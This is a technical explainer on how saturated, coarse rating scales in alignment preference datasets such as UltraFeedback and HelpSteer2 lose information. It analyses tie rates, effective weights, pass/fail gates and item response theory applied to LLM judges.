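# Ceiling effects and low-resolution rating scales in alignment preference datasets

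## How ratings become training data, and where a ceiling appears

A preference dataset records which of several responses to a prompt a rater judged better. Developers use these datasets late in a language model's training to bring its answers closer to what people want, which is a large part of what they call alignment. Often the rater scores each response on several rating dimensions instead of giving a single verdict. These dimensions are separate qualities, such as helpfulness, truthfulness or coherence, usually scored on a scale of about five points. A written rubric defines each score.

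As language models have improved, some rating dimensions have become saturated, meaning that most responses now get the highest score. Ratings on these dimensions can't distinguish between responses that share the top score, even when the responses differ in quality. Statisticians call this loss of measurable differences a ceiling effect. It matters because the common training methods rely on differences between responses.

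### From a prompt to a preference pair

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built the 2023 dataset UltraFeedback from 63,967 prompts and a pool of 17 language models, from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. For each prompt, they drew four models at random. For example, a prompt asking for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements went to Falcon-40B-Instruct, GPT-4, LLaMA2-70B-Chat and UltraLM-13B. They also gave each model a randomly drawn principle to follow, such as admitting uncertainty, so that the responses would vary more.

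GPT-4 then acted as the LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares responses. It scored instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness from 1 to 5. It saw all four responses to a prompt together and had to write a reason for each score. For the vitamin D prompt, Falcon's response got a 3 on instruction following for lack of detail, and GPT-4's own response got a 4 for much the same reason. LLaMA2-70B-Chat and UltraLM-13B both got a 5, with nearly interchangeable reasons.

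Cui and colleagues then reduced the scores to one number per response by taking the plain average of the four dimensions. A one-point lead on one dimension therefore moves the average by a quarter of a point, and a dimension on which two responses tie adds nothing to the gap between them. Scoring the dimensions separately seems to have helped a little. Across four test sets, their reward model agreed with human choices 71.0% of the time when trained on the averaged scores, against 69.9% when trained on GPT-4's single overall score. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate scoring, though, because GPT-4 gave the overall scores to one response at a time.

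The averages are used to form preference pairs, each made of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Four responses per prompt make six possible pairs, or 383,802 over the whole dataset. Cui and colleagues trained on 340,025, and tied averages could explain the shortfall. Many later projects used a "binarized" version built with a simpler rule. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes the rule as taking the response with the highest overall score as chosen and drawing the rejected one at random from the other three. If two responses tie for the highest score, something other than the score has to decide which is chosen. The other top scorer is then drawn as the rejected response one time in three, which produces a pair whose preference label has no support in the ratings.

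### What training takes from a pair

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. Its training usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning comparisons into scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

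Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training loss by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

When the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response's reward is higher by 1, the probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. If it is higher by 3, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. Training therefore raises the chosen response's reward relative to the other's, most strongly in pairs that the reward model still orders wrongly.

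The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 2 and 1 give the same probability as 102 and 101. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. This holds because the loss only compares responses to the same prompt. The data therefore don't determine whether answers to an easy question should get higher rewards overall than answers to a hard one. Adding such an amount to the rewards also doesn't change which language model is best under the usual training objective.

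That objective asks for high reward and subtracts a penalty, with a strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The older method first fits a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning to pursue the objective. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Rafailov and colleagues begin from the known solution to the objective. If p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to response y, the best model gives it

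p(y) = p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the Bradley-Terry loss with β log(p/p₀) in place of the reward:

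loss = −log σ(β log(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − β log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected))).

Standard DPO uses only which response was chosen and which was rejected, not their ratings, so a pair with average ratings of 5.00 and 4.75 has the same form as a pair with 5.00 and 1.00. Lambert describes this reduction as the most common practice for reward models too. One exception is the reward model that Cui and colleagues trained, whose loss also includes the score margin (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's).

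### Two collection formats

For *HelpSteer2*, which NVIDIA released in 2024, Wang, Dong and colleagues turned ratings into rewards differently, using human raters, fewer responses per prompt and a training method that doesn't require pairs of responses.

| | UltraFeedback (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 63,967 | 10,681 |
| Responses per prompt | 4 | 2 |
| Rater | GPT-4 | At least three people |
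| Dimensions | Instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | 0 to 4 |
| Route to a reward | Average the scores, form pairs, train on the pairs | Train a model to predict each score, then take a weighted sum |

About 1,000 raters in the United States scored the responses. Each rater scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which Wang and colleagues found made the scores better calibrated against each other. If the first three raters differed by more than two points on helpfulness, the team added two more and kept the three sets of scores that agreed best. It dropped the prompt if the remaining raters still differed by more than two points.

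Their reward model outputs five numbers for each response, one per dimension, and training minimises the squared error between them and the human scores. A weighted sum of the five numbers gives the reward. For the larger of their two models, the weights were 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. The team searched for the weights that gave the best result on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The absolute level of a score therefore affects what this model learns, but when the model is used to choose between two responses, the choice again depends only on the difference between their rewards.

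The negative weight shows that a 4 does not always mean "best". The complexity and verbosity scales run from simple to expert and from terse to wordy, and a good answer may fall anywhere on them. Many top scores are a concern mainly on dimensions where more is better, such as coherence, which averaged 3.64 out of 4 in HelpSteer2.

Both formats still matter in 2026. Lambert traces the preference data behind Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, to an expanded UltraFeedback method, and in *Lecture 8* names the HelpSteer series as the best example of openly published human preference data. Some newer projects avoid rating altogether. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took each chosen response from a large Qwen 3 model and each rejected one from a very small Qwen 3 model, and assumed the large model's response was better.

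### Where the ceiling appears

The ceiling appears at the scoring step, before any averaging or pairing. Part of the problem is granularity, the number of distinct scores a scale offers, which is five per dimension in both datasets. Averaging four dimensions, as in UltraFeedback, gives 17 possible values between 1 and 5, but only if the separate scores vary.

A coarse scale loses small differences in every category, but the top category can also hide large ones because, unlike the middle categories, it has no upper limit. On a five-point scale, a 5 covers every response better than a 4, however much better. In UltraFeedback's rubric for instruction following, a 5 means that the response "fully aligns, meets all requirements", so two responses that do this get the same score even if one does it more skillfully.

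Recent models often reach that category. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, rebuilt the UltraFeedback pipeline with 30 open-weight models from 12 families, and the recent large ones repeatedly scored close to perfect. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) took pairs of responses for which GPT-4 had already chosen a preferred one, and had other LLM judges rate each response separately. On a ten-point scale, the preferred responses often scored above 8 and the others only slightly lower. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B in only 16.9%. Agreement rose sharply when ties also counted, so the judges were mostly failing to separate the responses rather than preferring the wrong one.

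Two responses can both get the top score because they are equal on the rated dimension, or because they differ above the point where the top category begins. In an invented example that includes both cases, a prompt asks for walking directions from a station to a museum, and three responses each have some level of latent coherence, a continuous quality that the rating is supposed to reflect but nobody observes directly. Latent coherence runs from 0 to 10, and the judge gives a 5 to any response at 8 or above.

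| Response | Latent coherence | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| A: four clear steps in order | 8.3 | 5 |
| B: the same four steps, reworded | 8.3 | 5 |
| C: four steps, each picking up exactly where the last one ended | 9.6 | 5 |

The dataset records both comparisons, A with B and A with C, as 5 against 5. The tie between A and B is correct, and a finer scale would still show it. But A and C differ by 1.3, and the recorded scores don't show this difference.

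Nobody can tell the two cases apart from those scores. Swapping the latent values of A and C would leave the recorded column unchanged, so the scores don't even show which of the two was higher. Counting the 5s across a whole dataset doesn't distinguish the cases either. If 90% of responses get the top score for coherence, the responses may be almost uniformly clear, or the judge may have set a low bar. Real judges are less consistent than this one, but an occasional 4 could come from a weaker response or from the judge being briefly stricter.

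It can also help to give the same responses to a second judge. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports such a comparison, using candidate solutions to research-level mathematics problems scored from 1 to 10. Two judges from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS family used a broad part of the scale, while two Qwen3 judges, especially the larger one, put most of their scores close to 10. Because the solutions were the same, the pile-up must come at least partly from the Qwen3 judges. A wide spread doesn't prove good judgement, since random scores would also spread out. But when their scores were averaged over 64 runs, the GPT-OSS judges ranked the solutions in much the same order under differently worded instructions, with correlations above 0.9. Random scoring would not produce that consistency, though a consistent mistake could.

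Another option is to have the same judge compare two responses directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could give each response any score from 0 to 100, yet 67% of pairs tied. A scale with many points does not help much if the judge uses few of them. The experimenters then showed GPT-5 both responses in 7,000 pairs and asked which was better, allowing ties. It almost always picked one, and its choices recovered information that the separate scores had hidden. The experiment counted ties anywhere on the scale, so it is evidence about coarse scoring in general more than about the top category. Still, the results make it hard to treat equal scores as proof that the judge saw no difference.

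## What a saturated dimension adds to the preference signal

Equal scores can hide a real difference in quality, but a training method that starts from the scores can only use the differences they record. Write s₁(A) for the score of response A on the first dimension, w₁ for that dimension's weight, and so on for the other dimensions. The combined score S is the weighted sum of the separate scores. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

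S(A) − S(B) = w₁(s₁(A) − s₁(B)) + w₂(s₂(A) − s₂(B)) + …

with one term per dimension. If both responses get a 5 for coherence, the coherence term is w(5 − 5) = 0. It drops out at any weight, so giving coherence more weight does nothing for this pair. A tie at 2 has the same effect, but saturation makes ties common.

### How often two responses tie

If 80% of responses get the top score for coherence, and the scores of the two responses in a pair are independent, both get the top score in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. If another 15% of responses get a 4 and the remaining 5% get a 3, ties at those scores raise the total share of ties to 66.5%.

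In practice, responses to the same prompt tend to get similar scores, because some prompts are easier to answer clearly than others. Let p be the chance that a response to a given prompt gets the top score. The share of pairs in which both responses get it is the average of p² over all prompts, which equals

(average of p)² + variance of p.

Any variation in p between prompts therefore raises the share above 64%. If p is 95% for half of the prompts and 65% for the other half, the average is still 80%, but both responses get the top score in 66% of pairs. In the extreme case, where either all or none of the responses to each prompt get the top score, the share is 80%.

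The number of ties also depends on which responses are compared. In HelpSteer, the 2023 predecessor of HelpSteer2, a single model wrote all four responses to each prompt, which makes similar scores likely. The two responses in HelpSteer2 always come from different sources, and UltraFeedback draws on 17 models of very unequal strength. Pairing a strong response with a weak one reduces ties but can't eliminate them when most scores are at the top of the scale. If 80% of scores are at the top, the remaining 20% can appear in at most 40% of the pairs, so at least 60% still tie.

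### Nominal and effective weight

The number w that multiplies a dimension's score is its nominal weight. Its effective weight is its share of the actual variation in the combined score, which can be very different. For dimension k, the contribution to the variance of S is

w_k · Cov(s_k, S) = w_k² · Var(s_k) + the sum of w_k · w_j · Cov(s_k, s_j) over all other dimensions j.

These contributions add up to the variance of S. If two uncorrelated dimensions have equal nominal weights and standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.3, the first accounts for 94% of the variance and the second for 6%. For preference pairs, the same formula applies to the score differences within each pair, since anything that raises both responses' scores equally cancels out.

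If coherent responses also tend to be correct, the covariance between the two scores increases coherence's effective weight, but the correctness score already contains much of the information that coherence adds. A dimension with a large effective weight therefore may not supply separate information.

A dimension with a small effective weight can still decide some labels. When all the other dimensions tie, a one-point difference on that dimension determines which response wins, and standard DPO then treats the pair like any other.

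### Coherence from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2

Coherence shows what saturation does to a real dimension. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, collected ratings for 37,120 responses on the five dimensions that HelpSteer2 later reused. The responses came from a model with 43 billion parameters, and one person rated each response without comparing it with the others. For HelpSteer2, the team used several newer models as well. Wang and colleagues published these statistics for the two datasets, both on a scale from 0 to 4:

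| Dimension | Mean, HelpSteer → HelpSteer2 | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 → 2.87 | 0.98 → 1.27 | 1 → 1 |
| Correctness | 2.84 → 2.96 | 0.99 → 1.27 | 0.85 → 0.94 |
| Coherence | 3.30 → 3.64 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.63 → 0.50 |
| Complexity | 1.44 → 1.70 | 0.82 → 0.70 | 0.24 → 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 1.53 → 2.00 | 0.93 → 0.76 | 0.26 → 0.06 |

The means and standard deviations also limit how many responses can have received a 4 for coherence, assuming that the recorded scores are whole numbers. In HelpSteer2, responses fall short of 4 by 0.36 points on average. If every shortfall were one point, 36% of responses would score below 4. The standard deviation implies that some shortfalls are larger, so fewer than 36% do. The share of responses scoring 4 is between 69% and 73% in HelpSteer2, compared with 40% to 49% in HelpSteer, so coherence became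 saturated only in the second dataset. If the coherence scores of the two responses to a HelpSteer2 prompt were independent, both would be 4 in roughly half of all pairs.

Measured by squared correlation, coherence shared 40% of its variance with helpfulness in HelpSteer and 25% in HelpSteer2, while the share for correctness rose from 73% to 89%. Wang and colleagues attribute both changes to the stronger models. They argue that most responses were now coherent, so coherence could explain less of the difference in helpfulness, and factual accuracy became more decisive.

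That explanation is plausible, but the two datasets differ in other ways. HelpSteer2 combined at least three people's ratings and dropped prompts where they strongly disagreed about helpfulness. Less noise in the ratings would raise the correlation between correctness and helpfulness even if the responses had stayed the same. Helpfulness scores were also more spread out in HelpSteer2, so the same amount of variation in coherence could account for less of the variation in helpfulness.

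The correlation also doesn't show how much a lapse in coherence matters. A better measure is the slope of a straight line that predicts helpfulness from coherence, which equals the correlation times the ratio of helpfulness's standard deviation to coherence's. A response that scored one point lower on coherence scored, on average, 0.81 points lower on helpfulness in HelpSteer and 0.97 points lower in HelpSteer2. Low coherence scores were rarer in HelpSteer2, but the average drop in helpfulness that went with them was at least as large.

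Much of that drop overlaps with correctness, though. In the original HelpSteer data, Wang and colleagues fitted a linear regression predicting helpfulness from the other four dimensions, which together explained 73.0% of its variance. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so coherence, complexity and verbosity together added only about 0.3 percentage points. All four effects were statistically significant, but with 37,120 responses even a very small effect can be. Coherence therefore added almost nothing to this prediction even before it was saturated. However, the same person gave all the scores for a response, so their general impression of its quality may have made the scores more correlated than the qualities themselves.

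### How much coherence contributes to the reward

For their larger reward model, built on the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4, Wang and colleagues gave coherence a weight of 0.46, more than half as much again as helpfulness. Multiplying each published weight by the standard deviation of the corresponding human scores gives a rough idea of what it contributes:

| Dimension | Nominal weight | Standard deviation of scores | Product |
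|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 1.27 | 0.38 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | 0.76 | −0.25 |

By this measure, coherence contributes less than helpfulness and about a third as much as correctness. Helpfulness and correctness are also strongly correlated, which widens the gap. Their weighted sum has a standard deviation of 1.30, more than four times that of weighted coherence.

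The narrower spread of coherence only partly explains its loss of influence, because a dimension can also lose influence when the others start to vary more. The standard deviation of coherence fell by 16% between the two datasets, while that of correctness rose by 28%. Even with its old spread, coherence would contribute 0.35, still well behind correctness.

These products are approximate because the reward model adds up its own predictions, not the human scores. Predictions usually vary less than the scores the model was trained on, and the gap is likely to be largest for dimensions that are hard to predict. Predictions also have decimals, so two responses with the same human score will rarely get the same prediction. The small difference between the two predictions could reflect a real difference in coherence that the model learned to detect from other examples, or just noise.

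The weights also call for caution, because the team tuned them on RewardBench, the benchmark on which it reported the result. Tuning can raise a dimension's weight to make up for its narrow spread, but it can also fit peculiarities of the benchmark. The exact values mattered little. Searching in steps of 0.1 instead of 0.01 lowered the RewardBench score by 0.1 percentage points, and allowing only whole-number weights lowered it by 0.2. Using the helpfulness prediction alone lowered it by 1.0 point, so the other four dimensions together helped, at least with weights tuned on this benchmark.

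A later experiment had the opposite result. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on all five dimensions and another on helpfulness alone, both starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The helpfulness-only model scored 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 92.4 for the five-dimension model. It scored 2.2 points higher on ordinary chat, 0.6 higher on safety and 0.7 higher on reasoning, but 1.3 lower on Chat-Hard, where the task is to tell a good response from a great one.

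This comparison doesn't isolate coherence, because it removed four dimensions at once. If dropping verbosity helped and dropping coherence hurt, the overall result could look the same. The two models also used different learning rates, each chosen by a search. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so a score near 93% has a standard error of about half a point even if every task counts equally, and the 0.6-point gap could be chance. The experiment does show that a reward model can perform about as well on this benchmark without separate coherence scores. Coherence may still matter, since people can take clarity into account when they rate helpfulness.

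NVIDIA later used coherence to build some preference pairs but not others. When selecting training pairs with its 70B reward model, the HelpSteer2 team dropped complexity and verbosity but kept coherence, scoring responses as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. The team chose these weights because they best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts. When it made pairs directly from the human scores, it used only helpfulness and discarded ties, which removed about 29% of the training pairs. The next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), consists of human preferences across a wider range of tasks and languages. Reward models trained on it scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, roughly 10 points above the best earlier results.

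### What UltraFeedback loses in a single verdict

UltraFeedback has four dimensions on which a higher score is better, so several can be saturated at once. *MAPES* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports counts of how often UltraFeedback's separate scores support the overall verdict. Its method trains a small add-on to a language model for each dimension and then merges the four, so Kim and Lee had to decide which dimension's add-on to train on each preference pair.

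They started from the binarized version of UltraFeedback and removed pairs with missing ratings, very long texts or an overall preference that didn't favour the chosen response, which left 43,080 pairs. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's on each dimension and assigned the pair to the dimension with the largest positive gap.

In 5,417 pairs (12.6%), the chosen response scored no higher than the rejected one on any dimension. This could not happen if the overall preference came from the average of the four scores, because a response with a higher average must score higher on at least one dimension. The preference probably came from the single overall score that GPT-4 gave each response when it wrote feedback. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) reproduces the prompt, which asks for a score from 1 to 10 after the feedback.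 Because this scale has more points than the dimension scales and GPT-4 saw only one response at a time, the overall scores could differ where the dimension scores tied, or even contradict them.

The count doesn't show how many of the 5,417 pairs tied on all four dimensions, because it also includes pairs in which the chosen response was behind on some. Nor does it show how many were ties at the top. Kim and Lee discarded these pairs for lack of a clear signal and assigned the other 37,663 as follows:

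| Dimension, in tie-breaking order | Pairs assigned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 14,169 | 38% |
| Honesty | 11,393 | 30% |
| Truthfulness | 5,749 | 15% |
| Instruction following | 6,352 | 17% |

The counts in this table depend partly on the order of the dimensions, so they are not a ranking of how well the dimensions separate responses. When two or more dimensions tied for the largest gap, Kim and Lee assigned the pair to the one listed first. For example, if the chosen response scored 5 on everything and the rejected one scored 4, the pair counted towards helpfulness. Equal gaps are likely to be common on a five-point scale, so this rule could inflate the helpfulness count considerably. Instruction following received only pairs in which its gap was larger than all the others.

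One comparison holds despite this skew. Instruction following must have had the largest gap on its own more often than truthfulness did, because truthfulness won ties between the two and still ended up with fewer pairs. Saturated truthfulness scores would produce this pattern, but so would truthfulness gaps that usually came with equally large gaps on other dimensions.

A histogram of scores for each dimension would help settle this. Cui and colleagues instead published average scores by model and dimension, which don't show how many responses got a 5. Across all dimensions, the averages range from 2.60 for Pythia-12B to 4.50 for GPT-4. GPT-4 could average 4.50 only if about half or more of its scores were 5s. Much of the variation in UltraFeedback therefore came from weak models, and a dataset built only from strong models would have more ties on the same scale. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient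 Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) still uses the plain average of the four scores as its measure of quality, and Melikidze and colleagues kept the 1-to-5 scale for their newer pool of models.

Reducing four scores to one verdict loses information even when none of them tie. Consider an invented pair:

| | Instruction following | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
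| Response P | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.25 |
| Response Q | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.00 |

P has the higher average score, so it becomes the chosen response. Training then favours all of P, including its false statements, and the label doesn't record P's three-point deficit on truthfulness. Kim and Lee's method wouldn't record the deficit either, because it would use this pair to teach helpfulness, where P's lead is largest.

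The separate scores seem to hold information useful for training. When Kim and Lee selected at random instead of by score gap, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on five benchmarks fell from 49.0 to 45.3. This suggests that it matters which dimension separates a pair, although the evidence comes from a single training method designed around these gaps.

*Helpful or Safe?* compares three scorers with the chosen-or-rejected labels on 500 random UltraFeedback pairs. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. The third scorer, trained to judge safety, agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly but significantly less than chance. The paper interprets the labels as reflecting a particular balance between helpfulness and safety. But UltraFeedback never scored safety separately, so its original four scores couldn't have preserved that information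 either. The result is more a reason not to treat the label as a general measure of quality than a measurement of what was lost by reducing four scores to one label.

### Rare failures and pass/fail gates

A saturated dimension may still be worth keeping. Most responses may be truthful, but a truthfulness score can identify the few that aren't, and those could do real damage. Correlations and effective weights are poor measures of this value because they depend on how often such failures occur. If one response in 1,000 had a failure that lowered its helpfulness by four points, these failures would account for only about 1% of the variance in HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores.

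How useful a dimension is for ranking responses depends on how often it separates them and how often it is right when it does. Saturation directly reduces how often it separates them but need not affect how often it is right. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported evidence in *ENCORE* that appears to favour concentrated scores. They had Llama 3 70B rate the responses in about 70,000 preference pairs from 0 to 1 on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule they calculated the entropy of its scores, which is low when most scores take the same few values and highest when all values are equally common. Rules with lower entropy agreed with human preferences more often, with a correlation of −0.93 between entropy and accuracy across the ten rules.

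Li and colleagues gave more weight to rules whose scores had low entropy. Their reward model scored 88.5% on RewardBench's safety tasks, compared with 85.5% when the rules were weighted equally. This might suggest that a saturated dimension deserves extra weight, since its scores also have low entropy.

Very different score distributions can have similarly low entropy. If a rule scores half of the responses 0 and half 1, the entropy is 0.69, measured with natural logarithms. If a second rule gives 80% a 5, 15% a 4 and 5% a 3, it is 0.61. But the first rule could separate every pair that contains one safe and one unsafe response, while the second leaves two thirds of independently drawn pairs tied. Li and colleagues' definition of accuracy counts a tie as a miss, so a rule that tied in 64% of pairs could be at most 36% accurate. Their best rules probably gave clearly different scores to safe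 and unsafe responses.

The extended version, *ENCORE* (2025), considers a rule that gives every response the same score. It calls this unlikely with a capable judge and suggests that such scores could reflect justified confidence that every response is safe. Even if so, the rule would give no reason to prefer one response over another. The paper shows that during training, the adjustment to a rule's weight is a sum over all pairs, with each pair's part multiplied by the difference between the rule's two scores, so a tie contributes zero. Weighting by entropy would still give a constant rule the largest weight, but this wouldn't change the ranking of any responses because both sides of each pair would receive the same addition.

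Averaging works poorly for a dimension meant to identify rare failures, because high scores on other dimensions can offset a failure, as with response P above. The alternative is a pass/fail gate, a minimum score that a response must reach before its other scores count. With a gate at 4 for truthfulness, P fails and Q passes, so Q becomes the chosen response despite its lower average. If both responses pass, the remaining dimensions determine the preference. If both fail, the developer can discard the pair.

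A gate suits a saturated dimension because it works without fine distinctions among good responses, as long as the judge reliably scores failures below the cut-off. But it discards differences above the cut-off, and one mistaken score can reverse a preference. If the scores were averaged instead, each point of error would shift UltraFeedback's combined score by only a quarter of a point.

Researchers already apply cut-offs to these datasets. In one test, *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) counts an UltraFeedback response as correct only if it scored 5 on both honesty and truthfulness. In another, a 4 on both helpfulness and instruction following is enough. *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on steering models by adjusting their internal activity, describes an earlier method that kept only HelpSteer examples with coherence above 3 and helpfulness above 2. In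 *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test of reward models in which a response needs a 4 to count as coherent but only a 3 to count as helpful. Of the 9,829 coherence ratings in their training data, 6,706 were 4s, but they had selected these ratings partly to balance the classes, so the proportion doesn't describe the full dataset.

These uses select or classify responses, so they don't test whether a gate trains a better model than an average does. They tend to put the cut-off for a saturated dimension at the top score, which is doubtful if the aim is to catch serious failures. HelpSteer's rubric gives a 3 to a response with "one or two places where the wording is confusing", which is a minor fault. By the same calculation as before, a gate that required a 4 for coherence would reject 27% to 31% of HelpSteer2's responses. Requiring at least a 3 would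 reject 2% to 10%, the ones that raters found at least a little unclear throughout or in whole sections. The lower cut-off also depends less on telling a 3 from a 4, which matters because HelpSteer2's raters agreed much less on coherence than on helpfulness.

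## Measuring lost information with item response theory

Counts of ties and effective weights describe the scores in a dataset, but not how precisely those scores reflect response quality. Item response theory can estimate that precision if its assumptions about how raters turn quality into scores roughly hold. Psychometricians developed the theory from the 1950s onwards to infer a test-taker's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty.

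In a preference dataset, the response plays the role of the test-taker, and its latent quality plays the role of ability. The test question can be a rating dimension or a prompt that asks an LLM judge for a score. A lenient rubric is like an easy question that nearly everyone gets right, so it reveals little about which responses are best. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles, treating 17 LLM graders as the test-takers and students' answers as the questions to measure the graders' ability.

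### The graded response model

Early item response theory dealt mostly with answers that were either right or wrong. Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, extended it to answers graded in several ordered steps. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply her graded response model to LLM judges. They derive the model by assuming that a judge's impression of a response equals the response's latent quality θ plus a random error. Category boundaries divide the range of impressions into bands, and the judge gives the score for the band that contains its impression.

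If b_k is the category boundary for score k, the probability of a score of k or higher is

P*_k = σ(a(θ − b_k)),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. At the boundary itself, the probability is 50%. The number a is the discrimination, which determines how sharply the probability changes around the boundary. A response one unit above the boundary gets at least that score 88% of the time if a is 2, but only 62% of the time if a is 0.5.

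On a scale from 1 to K, every response gets at least the lowest score and none gets more than the highest, so P*_1 = 1 and P*_(K+1) = 0. The probability of exactly score k is

P_k = P*_k − P*_(k+1).

A five-point scale has four boundaries, none of them above the top category. Latent quality has no natural unit, so researchers usually set its average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

Fitting the model means finding the qualities, boundaries and discriminations that best explain a whole table of scores. This requires several ratings of each response, since a single 5 could come from a good response or a low boundary. The model also assumes local independence, meaning the errors in different ratings of the same response are unrelated.

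When a response gets the top score in every rating, those scores become more likely under the model the higher its quality is assumed to be, so the ratings alone can't give a finite estimate of its quality. Choi and colleagues get a finite estimate by assuming in advance that latent quality follows a normal distribution. But the model still provides no basis for ranking one response with straight 5s above another.

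### How much information a score carries

Information measures how precisely a rating locates latent quality. A score is informative if a small change in quality would noticeably change the probability of getting it. In the graded response model, the probability of score k changes at the rate a · P_k · (1 − P*_k − P*_(k+1)). Samejima's information function squares this rate, divides it by P_k and adds up the results for all scores:

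I(θ) = a² × the sum over k of P_k · (1 − P*_k − P*_(k+1))².

The standard error of the estimated quality is about 1/√I, where I is the information. Information adds up across ratings with independent errors, so four equally informative ratings give half the standard error of one. The 1/√I formula is accurate only for many ratings and is a rough guide for a single one.

Suppose that a judge with a discrimination of 2 uses a five-point scale with boundaries at −3, −2, −1 and 0. Each score contributes the following amounts at two levels of latent quality:

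| Score | Probability at −1 | Information at −1 | Probability at +2 | Information at +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.07 | under 0.1% | 0.000 |
| 2 | 10.1% | 0.30 | under 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 3 | 38.1% | 0.22 | 0.2% | 0.009 |
| 4 | 38.1% | 0.22 | 1.6% | 0.060 |
| 5 | 11.9% | 0.37 | 98.2% | 0.001 |
| Total | | 1.18 | | 0.07 |

At a quality of −1, several scores are plausible, so learning which one the judge gave narrows down the response's quality. At +2, a 5 is almost certain, so seeing one adds almost no information. Most of the information at that level comes from the rare 4s. Reaching a standard error of 0.5 would take 4 independent ratings of a response at −1, but 57 of a response at +2.

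As responses improve, more of them fall in this uninformative region. If latent quality in the example has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, half of the responses get a 5. If stronger models raise the mean to +1, more than three quarters do.

Adding a sixth score helps if its boundary is in the right place. The next table compares the original scale with two six-point versions, one with an extra boundary at +2 and the other at −1.5.

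| Latent quality | Information, original scale | With a boundary at +2 | With a boundary at −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 0 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| +1 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| +2 | 0.07 | 1.02 | 0.07 |

The boundary at +2 makes the scale about fourteen times as informative there. The boundary at −1.5 falls between two existing ones and adds little even at −1.5 itself, where information rises from 1.17 to 1.27. A boundary's position can therefore matter more than the number of points. A pass/fail question with its only boundary at +2 would have information of 1.00 at that quality, far more than the original five-point scale.

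A more consistent judge would not remove the ceiling. Doubling the discrimination to 4 raises the information at −1 from 1.18 to 4.14, but lowers it at +2 from 0.07 to 0.005, because the more consistent judge gives even fewer 4s to responses that good.

Samejima proved that splitting one score into two never reduces information if the other boundaries stay where they are. She also used questions from a reasoning test to show how small the gain can be. One question had four possible scores, whose boundaries spanned only 0.336 units. Another had three, with boundaries 0.812 units apart. Switching from right-or-wrong marking to graded scores added more information for the question with three scores than for the one with four.

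Her proof assumes that raters use the new score as the model describes. If they ignore it, the longer scale has no new boundary in practice. If it confuses them, they may also use the other scores less consistently.

### How reliably LLM judges measured quality

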